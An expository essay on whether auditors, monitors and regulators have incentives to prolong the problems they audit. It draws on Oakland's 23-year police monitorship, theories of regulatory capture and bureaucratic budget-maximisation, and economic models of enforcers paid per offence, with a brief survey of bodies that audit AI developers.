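# Auditing Bodies That Depend on the Problem They Audit

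## What it means for an auditor to depend on the problem

Auditors, inspectors and regulators exist because something has gone wrong, or because people fear that it will. Courts appoint monitors over police departments that break the law, governments send inspectors into factories, and accountants check company books on behalf of investors. All of them are paid for this work, and their income can come to depend on the problem continuing. People have long suspected that such bodies therefore keep the problem alive, exaggerate it or never quite finish dealing with it, but this suspicion is hard to check.

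The police department of Oakland, California, spent 23 years under a monitor of this kind. In 2000 a rookie officer reported abuses by a group of colleagues known as the Riders, and prosecutors charged four of them with offences that included false arrest, assault and planting evidence. In 2003 the city settled a lawsuit by 119 people for $11 million, according to ABC News' *Judge ends federal oversight of Oakland police department after 23 years* (2026). The department agreed to about fifty reforms, and an outside monitor was to report its progress to a federal judge. The settlement was supposed to last five years, with at most one two-year extension, but the judge extended it several times as the department missed its targets, Courthouse News reported. Robert Warshaw, a retired police chief, became the monitor in 2010. The city paid his two firms under annual contracts, and one renewal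 would have cost $887,076, according to East Bay Express' *Oakland City Council Questions Need for Court-Appointed Police Monitor, Delays Renewing Contracts*.

In February 2020 Oakland's police commission fired the chief, Anne Kirkpatrick, who then criticized the department's monitor, Warshaw, in an interview for KTVU's *Ousted Oakland police chief*. "It's a million-dollar contract," she said. "Where is the incentive to find you in compliance?" By KTVU's count the city had spent at least $16.7 million on monitoring since 2003, and the department still fell short on eight of 52 tasks. Jim Chanin, a lawyer for the people who had sued, replied that the city used to pay far more than that in abuse settlements, that Kirkpatrick had never complained to the court about Warshaw while in office, and that the police had begged for his appointment. Kirkpatrick had reasons to be angry, but her question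 is still fair.

### Who audits, who pays, and what ties them to the problem

In an audit, someone outside an organisation examines its conduct or product against a stated standard, for people who cannot easily check for themselves. The organisation being examined is the auditee. The party that commissions the audit need not be the one that pays for it. In Oakland, the police department was the auditee, a federal court commissioned the monitoring, and the city, to which the department belongs, paid. Job titles do not reliably identify auditors. The Justice Department's *Review of the Use of Monitors in Civil Settlement Agreements* (2021), which sets rules for monitors over American state and local governments, covers any third party with the job of checking compliance, whether the settlement calls it a monitor, trustee or auditor.

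The most obvious way an auditor can depend on a problem is for money. Private monitors are funded by fees, and public agencies by budgets that legislators vote for as long as they believe in the threat. In *Ironies of Social Control*, a study of how authorities contribute to the rule-breaking they fight, the sociologist Gary Marx quotes a former Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) agent on how its director, J. Edgar Hoover, followed alarming leaks to the press with appeals to Congress for more money and staff. Under Hoover, the FBI grew from a few hundred employees to 20,000. Marx also cites an estimate that about a fifth of American Communist Party members were at one point working for the FBI.

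Skills and careers also make auditors depend on the problem, though less visibly. Someone who has spent ten years learning to spot one kind of violation has little expertise to offer employers once that violation disappears. The Justice Department had this concern in mind when it advised that a lead monitor should serve only one jurisdiction at a time, after people it consulted complained that monitoring was becoming a "cottage industry".

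An auditor depends on the auditee for access wherever the auditee holds the evidence. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) decide who may examine their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out, and researchers who probe a model uninvited risk losing access or facing legal threats. Public standing is the vaguest form of dependence and perhaps the most general, since officials and journalists listen to an agency that deals with a grave problem.

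### Two dependences and three behaviours

An auditing body has problem dependence when its income, staff, skills or standing would shrink if the problem shrank. This differs from client dependence, where the auditee controls the body's income, access or future work. To tell the two apart, suppose every violation stopped tomorrow and the auditee stayed as friendly as ever. A body that would lose out depends on the problem. If it would lose out when the violations continued but the auditee took offence at the last report, it depends on the client.

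Client dependence predicts under-reporting, which means finding or stating less of the problem than is there. The auditee wants a clean report and can take its business elsewhere. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, give the familiar example of the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to grade their securities, and a bank that failed to get the top grade from one agency simply went to another. The agencies had no stake in bad securities as such. They needed the banks to come back. (Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public, is a close relative.)

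Problem dependence pushes the other way, and can do so through two behaviours. One is over-reporting, which means finding or stating more of the problem than exists, or widening its definition to keep the count up. The temptation is strongest under a contingent fee, a payment that depends on what the auditor finds, but quotas and performance figures can have a similar effect. Marx describes how the US Drug Enforcement Administration measured its success by arrests and kilos of heroin, which gave agents a reason to inflate minor cases.

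Non-completion means measuring the problem correctly but doing less than one could to end it. It benefits a body paid by the year, which keeps earning as long as the problem lasts, even if the problem does not grow. In Oakland, the monitor would have been over-reporting if it had failed the department on a task the department had completed, whereas leaving the department unsure how to complete the task would have been non-completion. Kirkpatrick complained that she never got clear metrics for some of the tasks, but this does not establish that the monitor held anything back.

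Problem dependence alone does not always favour the largest possible number, because a body with a stake in the problem also needs some success to persuade its backers that it is worth the money. The sociologist Howard Becker noticed that people who enforce rules for a living tend to claim both that the problem is close to a solution and that it is worse than ever, as summarised in the course notes in djjr-courses' *Becker*. Marx likewise allows that an agency may want statistics to show either its effectiveness or the size of its task.

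Many bodies are under both pressures. Oakland's monitor stood to lose the contract if the police complied with everything, and the city, which paid for the monitoring, could put pressure on the monitor if the reports became too embarrassing or too expensive. It did so in early 2017, when the city council extended the contracts by two months instead of a year while it reviewed the monitor's work. Chanin objected that Warshaw was an officer of the court and no ordinary contractor, which is true and must have reduced the pressure. Still, a body in this position may benefit most from a problem that shows steady progress but always has a few items outstanding. Oakland's 2020 score of 44 tasks met and eight unmet fits that pattern, but an honest monitor could also have reported that score if the easy reforms came first and the hard ones were left over.

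### Fixing a problem and reporting on it

A body's powers limit the ways it can preserve the problem it audits. Some bodies can reduce the problem directly, by issuing orders, dismissing people or repairing what is broken. They can also choose not to use these powers, and a few can make the problem worse. Marx recounts a 1973 case in which two informants followed Drug Enforcement Administration instructions to arrange a large heroin shipment to the United States. They recruited a buyer and a seller, neither of whom the authorities planned to prosecute. The plan was to seize the drugs and arrest the courier at the border, so the enforcers would be counting a violation they had created.

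A body that can only report can change the measured size of a problem, but it can change the problem itself only by influencing what others do, for instance by alarming a legislature or reassuring a buyer. Accusing it of prolonging the problem therefore means claiming that a slanted report led someone else to act differently, which requires evidence beyond the slant itself.

Warshaw moved from one position to the other in the same job. For the first two years his team only observed. Police Magazine's *Oakland Police Face Federal Takeover* (2012) reported that in January 2012 a judge instructed the police chief to consult Warshaw regularly on policies, tactics, promotions and discipline. In 2014 Warshaw also became compliance director, which according to *Oakland Leaders* gave him court authority to fire and discipline police commanders. His firm continued to grade the city four times a year.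 Before 2012 critics could accuse him at most of grading too harshly, but from 2014 they could also ask whether he was using his powers as quickly as he could, and whether he should be grading reforms he was partly directing.

### The Shirky principle

The general suspicion is known as the Shirky principle. In March 2010 Clay Shirky, a writer on the social effects of the internet, told an audience at the South by Southwest conference: "Institutions will try to preserve the problem to which they are the solution." The quotation history *Institutions will try to preserve the problem* traces the line's spread to a tweet by Jay Rosen, Shirky's colleague at New York University. The technology writer Kevin Kelly named the principle the following month in *The Shirky Principle*, a post on his blog, The Technium.

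Kelly rightly called Shirky's line an observation, since he offered examples and no data. His main example was that trade unions and management each give the other a reason to exist, until the two become a single system. Kelly also changes the claim as he retells it. Shirky said that institutions *try* to preserve the problem. Kelly says they often perpetuate it "inadvertently", and by the end of his post he says that every entity tends to prolong the problem it is solving. These are claims about motive, side effects and a universal tendency, and evidence for one need not support the others. Techdirt's *Institutions Will Seek To Preserve The Problem* compared Shirky's line with Upton Sinclair's older remark that it is hard for a man to understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it, and correctly added that the two make different points. Sinclair's man has a reason to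 overlook the problem, much like an auditor who depends on a client, whereas Shirky's institution has a reason to keep it.

The pattern could arise without anyone intending it. Kevin Corcoran, writing at Econlib in 2024, borrowed an argument from the political theorist Anthony de Jasay about which institutions last. Suppose two organisations share a cause and the problem shrinks. One admits the progress and cuts back, while the other insists that things are worse than ever and keeps raising money. After some years the second dominates the field, even if everyone in it is sincere. A commenter on the post replied that donors also have a say, that smallpox charities are now rare, and that one maker of early HIV drugs chose to close, with money still in the bank, when better drugs arrived. Neither side had more than anecdotes, and these are biased towards Shirky's view because people are less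 likely to notice institutions that finished their job and closed.

### What would count as evidence

When a problem outlasts its auditor's first contract, or even its fifth, that doesn't prove the auditor's fees are prolonging it, because the problem may simply be hard to fix. Oakland's police department was hard to reform, and it went through 16 chiefs in about two decades of oversight. In June 2022 a new judge, William Orrick, gave the department a year to show full compliance. Courthouse News' *Oakland Police Department nears end of federal monitoring after 23 years* recounts that by January 2023 he had received a report on how internal investigators had mishandled the case of a sergeant who failed to report crashing a police vehicle and who fired a gun inside a city building. The mayor fired the chief over it. These difficulties are enough to explain the slow reform without reference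 to the monitor's fees.

The ending is just as ambiguous. In May 2026 Warshaw certified all 51 reforms then on the list, which one wouldn't expect from someone trying to keep his contract. In September, weeks before the planned end, he reported that the department had slipped below its target of finishing 85% of serious misconduct investigations within 180 days. The shortfall was real, as the plaintiffs' lawyers also pointed to it and the police chief admitted it in court, though a cynic could call Warshaw's report a last bid to stay. Orrick ended the oversight anyway, on September 29.

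Better evidence has to show that an auditor's behaviour changes when the payoff from the problem's persistence changes, while the problem itself stays much the same. For police monitors, one would compare those paid by the year with those on a flat fee, in departments of similar difficulty. Kirkpatrick's explanation would gain support if the monitors on annual pay took longer to certify the same conduct, and would be doubtful if they took equally long, however large their bills. The comparison could still mislead if courts kept flat fees for the easy departments, so one also needs to know why the pay arrangements differ. The same test works for client dependence if one varies who chooses and pays the auditor. It does not require knowing the auditor's intentions, because an inadvertent response to an incentive shows up in behaviour just as a deliberate one does.

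By this standard, the Justice Department's memo states a concern. It refers to a monitor's possible incentive to "unduly extend a monitorship", and it recommends annual fee caps, which might be tied to the jurisdiction's progress, and a hearing within five years on whether to end the oversight. The department wanted to keep monitors from being seen, "rightly or wrongly", as profiteers. It drew on more than fifty listening sessions but did not measure whether pay had delayed any finding of compliance.

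### The bodies that audit AI

Auditing of AI companies is new, and several kinds of organisation do it or are preparing to. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous outside verification of leading developers' safety and security claims, based on deep access to unpublished company information, and calls for both nonprofit and for-profit auditors to do it. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR test what the most capable models can do. Commercial assurance firms sell similar checks, and the consultancy Accenture has entered the field in partnership with the AI company Anthropic. Independent verification organisations are private bodies that a state licenses or recognises to check AI systems against set standards. California created a status for such bodies in September 2026 without requiring developers to use them, and Connecticut has set up a pilot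 for up to five. Government offices, including the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the EU AI Office, test or supervise AI with public money. These organisations differ considerably in their funding and powers. An outside evaluator can report that a model is dangerous, but the developer has to fix it, and Kalkar and colleagues would bar verification organisations from selling repairs or advice to the companies they check.

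## Theories of capture and bureaucratic self-interest

Theories of bureaucratic self-interest differ from theories of regulatory capture in holding that an agency serves the officials who run it. Social scientists developed most of both between the 1950s and the early 1990s, mainly to explain why American regulators so often sided with railways and airlines, and why government departments grew. Few of them asked whether an agency prolongs the problem it exists to address. The answer has to be inferred from each theory, and several imply that agencies do something else.

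### Agencies that lose their public

Marver Bernstein (1955), in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission*, described regulatory commissions as having a life cycle. A reform movement, angry at an industry, persuades the legislature to set up a commission. The young commission pursues the industry vigorously. Over the years the reformers drift away, until only the companies still pay attention to the commission, and in old age it protects them.

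On this account, the abuses continue because the commission stops fighting them. The commission gains nothing from the abuses, but it needs to avoid conflict with the industry. This is a form of client dependence even though the industry pays it no fee, so one should expect an ageing commission to play the problem down.

Weingast (1978), in *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture*, pointed out that Bernstein never explained why the reformers drift away. If voters lose interest because abuses have become rarer, a commission that does its job well loses public support, so it has some reason to keep a few abuses in the news. It has no such reason if voters lose interest after a few years whatever happens.

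The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit from the start. Companies can ask the state for cash, but they would have to share it with every newcomer it attracted, so they usually do better if the state keeps newcomers out, hampers rival products or fixes prices. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in a new long-distance airline since its creation in 1938. In interstate trucking and bus services, the number of licensed carriers fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, while truck freight grew enormously.

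If the problem is too little competition, a captured agency makes it worse by design. But the companies, rather than the agency's officials, want the problem to last. The officials hardly figure in Stigler's theory, except as people who respond to rewards that others control. Stigler therefore thought it pointless to lecture commissioners about the public interest. He argued that getting a different commission would require changing its political support and rewarding commissioners "on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers".

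Stigler's evidence was about who benefits from regulation. In the early 1930s, American states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where the roads were good, and where railways carried freight over long distances, so trucks threatened them less. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in weight limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter of it for six-wheel trucks. A second test, on which occupations obtained licensing laws early, gave results that Stigler called "not robust". A ProMarket essay for the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article listed overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Sam Peltzman, an economist who built on Stigler's work, now prefers a milder version of the theory, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Drug safety rules, for instance, may improve health on balance and still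 favour large companies, which can afford the paperwork.

Weingast's more basic complaint was that the Interstate Commerce Commission's regulation of interstate trucking could not show whom Congress had meant to help by creating the commission. Congress set it up in 1887, long before trucks competed with railways. Stigler and Bernstein also could not explain agencies that recovered, such as the Federal Trade Commission, which returned to antitrust and consumer protection after years of sheltering small businesses from competition.

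Weingast argued that agencies follow legislators, and legislators follow whoever is rewarding them at the time, including ordinary voters when those voters care enough. He tested this on the budgets of regulators in five fields. He reasoned that an agency needs more money to protect a scattered public than to serve an organised industry, so its budget should show which of the two the legislature wants. His theory fitted the budgets in every field except food and drugs, where none of the theories did, and he called the results preliminary. If he was right, an agency does best when voters stay worried. This would tempt it to over-report problems, although legislators who answer to worried voters will also want some results to show them.

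### A bureau that wants a larger budget

William Niskanen argued that the head of a bureau will try to make its budget as large as possible, because salary, power, reputation and patronage all rise with the budget. Unlike a shop, which charges by the item, a bureau offers the legislature a whole year's activity for a single sum. Niskanen set out the core of the model in an article, *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), and then published the book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). The political scientists Miller and Moe judged that the book became the most influential case for blaming bureaucracy for the growth of government.

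Suppose the bureau inspects factories, each inspection costs 60, and the legislature values Q inspections at 100Q − Q². One more inspection adds about 100 − 2Q, which starts near 100 and falls to 60 at 20 inspections. Beyond that point, each inspection costs more than it adds. The 20 inspections are worth 1,600 and cost 1,200, a net gain of 400.

The bureau instead offers 40 inspections for 2,400 and nothing smaller. Forty inspections are worth 2,400 to the legislature, so it has no reason to refuse, but it gains nothing either. The last inspection costs 60 and is worth about 20. An efficiency expert would find no waste, since the whole budget is spent on inspections at their true cost.

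The bureau wastes money when inspections are cheap. If each costs 40, the bureau stops at 50 inspections because more would not increase what the legislature will pay. It then collects 2,500 for work that costs 2,000 and spends the other 500 unnecessarily.

All this depends on the legislature not knowing what inspections cost. Friedman, in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, explains that the bureau must deceive the legislature by exaggerating the cost of any smaller programme. In the example, it must convince the legislature that 20 inspections would cost at least 1,600. A legislature that discovered the true figure would order 20, and the budget would fall by half. Conybeare, in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, argued more generally that Niskanen's result holds only for a bureau that can extract the full value of every unit from its sponsor.

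### From too much activity to a preserved problem

The bureau in Niskanen's model does too much, nearly the opposite of what the Shirky principle predicts. If inspections reduce violations, 40 inspections reduce them more than 20 would. The public overpays, but it gets safer factories than it would have chosen to pay for.

This becomes a reason to preserve the problem if the legislature will pay less once violations fall and if this year's inspections reduce next year's violations. The 1968 article contains neither assumption, since Niskanen left changes over time for later work, but both are easy to add. If a successful year lowers the value of inspections from 100Q − Q² to 80Q − Q², the most the bureau can now sell is 20 inspections, for 1,200. The value of the first inspection has dropped by a fifth and the budget by half, so a bureau head who looks ahead has a good deal to lose from success.

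A bureau that wants to protect its budget by holding back also needs a way to do so without legislators noticing. They can count inspections, so the bureau would have to carry out the full number while choosing ones that do little lasting good, for example by returning to factories with small recurring faults and leaving the worst ones alone. The bureau head must also expect to still be there when success would lead to a smaller budget. Someone who plans to leave in two years might prefer to take credit for the success.

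Over-reporting requires much less, because an alarming report can raise this year's budget without anyone looking ahead. Niskanen expected bureaus to put a lot of effort into promoting demand for their services, including by talking of public "need" regardless of cost. He came closest to the Shirky principle in a remark on who would want to keep such a bureau going. The public would have little reason to, because the bureau has used up all the benefit. The main interest in continuing "the bureau (or a war)" would come from the bureau and its specialised suppliers.

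According to the student notes in adambrown.info's *Niskanen Bureaucrats and Politicians*, Niskanen later replaced the total budget as the officials' goal with the discretionary budget, the money left after the bureau has paid the true cost of its work. In the example, a bureau that makes 40 inspections for 2,400 has nothing left over. A bureau that wants the largest surplus makes 20, the efficient number, charges 1,600 and keeps 400. This bureau doesn't make excess inspections, but it still has a stake in the problem, because its surplus would fall from 400 to 100 if the value of its inspections fell to 80Q − Q².

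The original model did poorly when tested against data. If Niskanen was right, a fall in the cost of a service should raise output so much that total spending goes up. In the example, cutting the cost of an inspection from 60 to 55 takes the bureau from 40 inspections to 45 and its budget from 2,400 to 2,475. *Budget Maximizing Governmental Agencies* (1981) compared this prediction, and a related one about public employment, with existing research on government services and found support for neither. The reviews in *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991), edited by André Blais and Stéphane Dion, found that officials generally ask for more money, but the evidence that they get it, or gain much personally when they do, was considerably weaker. None of this work tested whether inspectors tolerate the violations that keep them employed.

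Legislators also have more control than the simple model implies. Niskanen's book first treats sponsors as passive, then as pursuing their own interests, and in his later work he accepted that they can monitor bureaus, though only as far as monitoring is worth the effort. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in 1984 that monitoring can take little effort, because legislators can wait for aggrieved people to complain, as a fire department waits for an alarm. Relying on complaints probably restrains over-reporting better than it restrains non-completion, because a company falsely accused by an inspector will complain, but people harmed by a lingering problem may not know that the agency could have ended it.

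### What officials want besides money

Anthony Downs described a wider range of officials in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). "Climbers" want power and promotion, "conservers" want to keep what they have, and others are loyal to a particular policy, to the bureau or to society as a whole. Growth suits many of them because it brings promotions, attracts ambitious recruits and lets a leader reward one group without taking from another. When growth stalls, the climbers tend to leave and the conservers gain influence.

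Downs also thought that as a bureau ages, its leaders care less about its original task and more about its survival. They may find a new problem to work on instead of protecting the original one. Downs regarded this readiness to change tasks as one reason bureaus seldom die, a claim researchers have since checked against records of agency closures. For an auditor, the easiest new task is often a broader version of the old one. An inspectorate that has dealt with the serious violations can start counting lesser ones under the same name, and its published totals will then hide the progress. It could also take on the lesser violations openly because they deserve attention, so the change of scope alone does not show that it is acting out of self-interest.

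The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy doubted that senior officials want their bureaus to grow. In *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991) he pointed out that raising a budget takes effort from the people at the top, while much of the money goes to junior staff, contractors or other public bodies. He argued that senior officials value interesting work in a small expert unit close to ministers, and will therefore reshape their bureaus to keep the policy work and pass routine tasks to others. This explains why senior officials have sometimes willingly gone along with contracting out and splitting up their own departments, which is hard to reconcile with Niskanen's theory. Dunleavy's argument fits inspectorates less well than bodies that hand out grants, because inspectorates spend most of their money on their own staff.

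Dunleavy's theory has an implication for unfinished problems, though he was not writing about them. An official who wants interesting work gains nothing from a large number of violations. Such an official may well prefer a problem that stays difficult and politically prominent, and may neglect the tedious last steps of solving it. The problem would then go unfinished because of boredom, even if finishing it threatened no one's budget, so paying the agency a flat fee would not prevent this.

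Professional norms work against several of these motives. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), James Q. Wilson distinguished officials whose careers depend on their agency from professionals who seek the esteem of colleagues elsewhere. An engineer who inflates a risk to please a budget committee may lose the respect of other engineers, which matters more to some people than the size of the agency. How much it matters presumably varies by field. Professional norms can also be biased. In Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's edited book on preventing capture, James Kwak describes regulators who sincerely adopt an industry's worldview, and Luigi Zingales asks whether special interests have captured the academic economists whose advice regulators rely on. Problem dependence could create a similar bias. If everyone in a specialism earns a living from one problem, an auditor's peers share the auditor's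 stake in it and may be slow to object to exaggeration.

### Enforcers and rule breakers

Sociologists came to the subject by observing police officers and other enforcers. In *Outsiders* (1963), Howard Becker distinguished crusaders, who campaign for a rule, from the officials who later enforce it. Crusaders want to end an evil. Enforcers may not care much about the rule itself, but they have to justify their jobs and want respect from the people they deal with. In Becker's view, enforcers claim both that their work is succeeding and that the problem is getting worse because they need to justify their jobs.

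Becker also noticed that enforcers tend to be pessimistic about human nature, and remarked that if people could reform for good, the enforcer's job would end. But enforcers would probably become pessimistic however they were paid, because they spend their days with people who break rules, often the same people repeatedly. Becker's theory is therefore better at predicting how agencies talk when they ask for funds than at predicting whether they hold back effort. Even what they say is hard to interpret, because a rise in arrests could reflect better policing or more crime, and an honest agency may not know which caused it.

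Marx went further, arguing that enforcers can cause the violations they are supposed to stop. One of the three ways he described is *escalation*, in which enforcement unintentionally provokes new offences. Boston ordered its police to enforce traffic laws more strictly, which led to more high-speed chases, with further offences and injuries. In the drug trade, a crackdown raises prices and drives out amateurs, which can leave the market to better organised criminals with larger profits.

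In *nonenforcement*, the authorities let some offences pass because they want something from the offender, usually information. One detective said the arrangement for a drug dealer who informed on others was "one for three", meaning that the dealer gave up one load and moved three. In *covert facilitation*, the authorities secretly encourage an offence, for instance by sending out a decoy or creating an opportunity to steal.

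Escalation, nonenforcement and facilitation need not involve budgets. Officers can unintentionally escalate a problem they would be glad to see vanish, and training reduces some forms of escalation, as with New York police who learned to calm family disputes. Nonenforcement gives the police a stake in keeping particular offenders active as sources, which resembles client dependence more than a need for crime in general. Quotas and promotion points link facilitation to problem dependence, because an officer who needs arrests gains from an offence that would not otherwise have happened. Marx cites an experienced cocaine smuggler who claimed that federal agents would let obvious amateurs go ahead and be arrested at the airport when a warning would have stopped them. A narcotics agent said that pressure on informants led them to invent cases, and called this an example of "how law enforcement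 is maintaining the problem".

Facilitation can also end a problem. After a series of bombings of churches and synagogues around Meridian, Mississippi, the FBI and local police helped pay $36,500 to two Ku Klux Klan members. In return, they arranged for the suspected bombers, also Klansmen, to attack a Jewish businessman's home, where the police were waiting. One bomber died, the police arrested the other, and the bombings stopped. One can object to this on several grounds, but the officers were clearly not trying to keep the bombings going.

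Marx drew on published accounts and on his own observations in 18 American police departments over seven years. He collected cases but did not measure how common they were, a limitation he acknowledged by quoting the proverb "for instance is not proof." He also noted that police supervisors commonly complain that patrol officers are too reluctant to act, which is hard to reconcile with the image of a bureaucracy eager for cases.

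### How much proof a charge of capture needs

The literature on industry capture had grown careless about evidence by the 2008 financial crisis, when commentators across the political spectrum blamed captured regulators. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, compare the typical argument to convicting a son of his father's murder because neighbours heard them quarrel. Bernstein and many later writers relied on an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the older such a commission got, the more it would lean towards the railways' view. Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter is evidence only that one man with a stake in the matter predicted capture.

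They also object to inferring a rule's purpose from its effects. Large textile companies stopped asking the government to change a cotton dust standard once they had met it, and the economist Kip Viscusi concluded that they valued the rule as a barrier to new competitors. He may be right, but rules also survive because American institutions make them hard to repeal, or because the public likes them.

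Carpenter and Moss set a stricter test, in which anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest required, show that regulation repeatedly moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. Some famous cases fail this test. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting, supposedly to protect existing stations from competition. Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the records and found no sign that the stations had exerted improper influence. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also wanted the decision. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer's study of mine safety found that political appointees changed how regulators enforced the rules, beyond any influence from the industry. This supports Weingast's view that elected politicians matter.

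The last part of the standard needs changing for problem dependence, which doesn't require an outside company to do anything. The accuser would have to show what a competent auditor without a stake in the problem would have found or done, that the actual auditor departed from it, and that the stake was the reason. The middle step is probably the hardest for non-completion, because a remedy that an agency never tried leaves very little record to check, unlike a false accusation.

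Moss and Carpenter write in the book's *Conclusion* that the fully captured regulator is "most likely a rarity". They distinguish weak capture, which makes a regulation less useful, from strong capture, which makes it worse than no regulation. If a rule brings benefits of 100 at a cost of 60, and capture wastes 20 of the benefits, the rule is still worth keeping. If capture wastes 50, the public would be better off without it. The same calculation applies to an auditor with a stake in the problem. An inspectorate that quietly left a tenth of all violations in place to protect its budget would deserve reform, but abolishing it would probably bring back many of the other nine tenths.

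## Models of monitors paid by what they find

In Niskanen's model, a bureau sells a year's work for a single sum. Economists who study law enforcement have mostly analysed a simpler arrangement, in which an enforcer earns a fee for each offender caught. This contingent fee ties income to the problem about as tightly as a contract can, since an enforcer with no offenders to catch earns nothing. But the economists who first recommended it were trying to solve a different problem.

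### Letting enforcers keep the fine

The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler wanted to prevent bribery in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974). Suppose an offence carries a fine of 1,000 and the inspector who discovers it earns a fixed salary. The inspector gains nothing by reporting the offence, while the offender would pay up to 1,000 to hide it, so any bribe below 1,000 leaves both better off. If the inspector keeps the fine, no bribe below 1,000 is worth taking. Becker and Stigler therefore proposed that private enforcers investigate and prosecute offences, keep the whole fine when they win, and pay the defendant's legal costs when they lose. Bribery is an extreme case of client dependence, and their proposal replaces it with a financial stake in the problem.

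The proposal had precedents. Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, noted that English authorities had for centuries paid bounties for convictions and shared fines with enforcers, but gradually stopped in the nineteenth century. They objected that a fine which deters offenders efficiently is the wrong size as a reward for enforcers. A fine of 10 that is certain to be imposed and a 1% chance of a fine of 1,000 cost an offender the same on average, but the second needs far less detective work. If enforcers can keep the 1,000, more of them look for offenders, the chance of detection rises well above 1%, and society spends the money that the high fine was meant to save. Landes and Posner called this overenforcement, which differs from over-reporting because the offences are real.

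When enforcers keep the fines they collect, competition between them can raise the chance of detection. Suppose 100 people have gains from an offence spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the fine is 1. People offend if their gain exceeds the expected fine, and each rise of 0.1 in the chance of detection costs enforcers 2. Under the formulas in Garoupa and Klerman's *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement*, competing enforcers raise the chance of detection to 0.8. Only 20 people then offend, and the enforcers catch 16 of them, collecting 16 in fines, which just covers their costs. A single enforcer stops at 0.4, where 60 people offend. It catches 24 of them, spends 8 and keeps a profit of 16.

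The single enforcer holds back because deterring offences reduces its future income. An enforcer with competitors keeps the whole fine for each extra offender it catches, while most of the income lost through deterrence falls on its rivals. Landes and Posner welcomed the single enforcer's restraint because they thought the main danger was too much enforcement. Polinsky (1980), in *Private versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, argued that an enforcer who expects strong deterrence to cut revenue may provide too little of it when the offence is very harmful. He concluded that public enforcement does better in many circumstances.

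Auditors often resemble the single enforcer. Oakland, for example, had one police monitor at a time, so no rival could be paid for pursuing violations that the monitor had left alone. Competition would help only if auditors competed to find violations, but credit rating agencies competed for clients.

Fees also reward enforcers for creating more cases. Landes and Posner listed four ways to do it: inventing an offence, accusing an innocent person of a real one, talking someone into an offence, and letting a crime go ahead when the enforcer could have stopped the attempt. Marx's cocaine smuggler accused federal agents of the last. Landes and Posner did not expect private enforcers to be worse than public ones in this respect. They argued that framing innocent people is usually expensive, because the truth is easier to prove, and that an enforcer who waits for a crime may lose the reward to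 someone quicker. An enforcer with no competitors does not face this second risk.

Garoupa and Klerman also consider enforcers who pay people to commit offences. If the fine is 50 and the reward is 80, an enforcer can pay an accomplice 60 to offend and submit to arrest. The accomplice gains 10 and the enforcer gains 20. Keeping the reward at or below the fine prevents this, but a reward below the fine makes bribery worthwhile again. A reward equal to the fine prevents both, though it may lead to too much enforcement, as Landes and Posner warned. Garoupa and Klerman report that in England between 1200 and 1900, bribery and paid offending appeared where their theory predicts.

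### What the paymaster cannot see

A more general difficulty arises when whoever pays the inspector sees only the number of offenders caught. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2016), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, analysed an authority that can observe neither how hard its inspector works nor how many people offend, while offenders have a good idea of their odds of being caught. For example, a company's head office may learn that one division recorded very few breaches of the safety code. The division may be strict, so that few people break the rules and most of those who do are caught (the black sheep of the title). It could equally be lax, so that many people break the rules and only an unlucky few are caught (the scapegoats).

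In their example the fine is again 1, so if the chance of detection is *p*, a share 1 − *p* of the population offends and the inspector detects a share *p*(1 − *p*). The table gives the results per 100 people for fines of 1 and 2. With a fine of 2, the share offending is 1 − 2*p* until it reaches zero.

| Chance of detection | Offenders, fine of 1 | Detected, fine of 1 | Offenders, fine of 2 | Detected, fine of 2 |
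|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80 | 16 | 60 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 75 | 18.75 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 24 | 20 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

With a fine of 1, detections rise with effort until *p* reaches 0.5, where half the population offends and the inspector catches half of them. Beyond that, detections fall because the drop in offending outweighs the higher chance of catching each offender. Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts offenders from 50 to 20 per 100 people and detections from 25 to 16, so an inspector paid per detection would earn less despite deterring many more people.

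Paying generously for exactly 16 detections doesn't fix this, because the inspector can also produce 16 detections at *p* = 0.2, where 80 people offend and the work takes much less effort. The two reports look identical and earn the same money, so the inspector chooses the easier option, however large the payment. A bonus for low numbers also fails, because an inspector who does no work detects nobody. Buechel and Muehlheusser prove that no payment based on the count can buy effort above the peak, even from a paymaster with unlimited funds, so at least 50 people in every 100 will go on offending.

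An inspector paid a fee per detection has problem dependence in the full sense, and loses income when offending falls too far. An inspector paid for exactly 16 detections does not want 80 people to offend, but prefers an easy job to a hard one. Both motives lead to non-completion, even though every reported violation is genuine. If a problem persists and the count is honest, the cause may therefore be an inspector who wants it to last or one who is saving effort.

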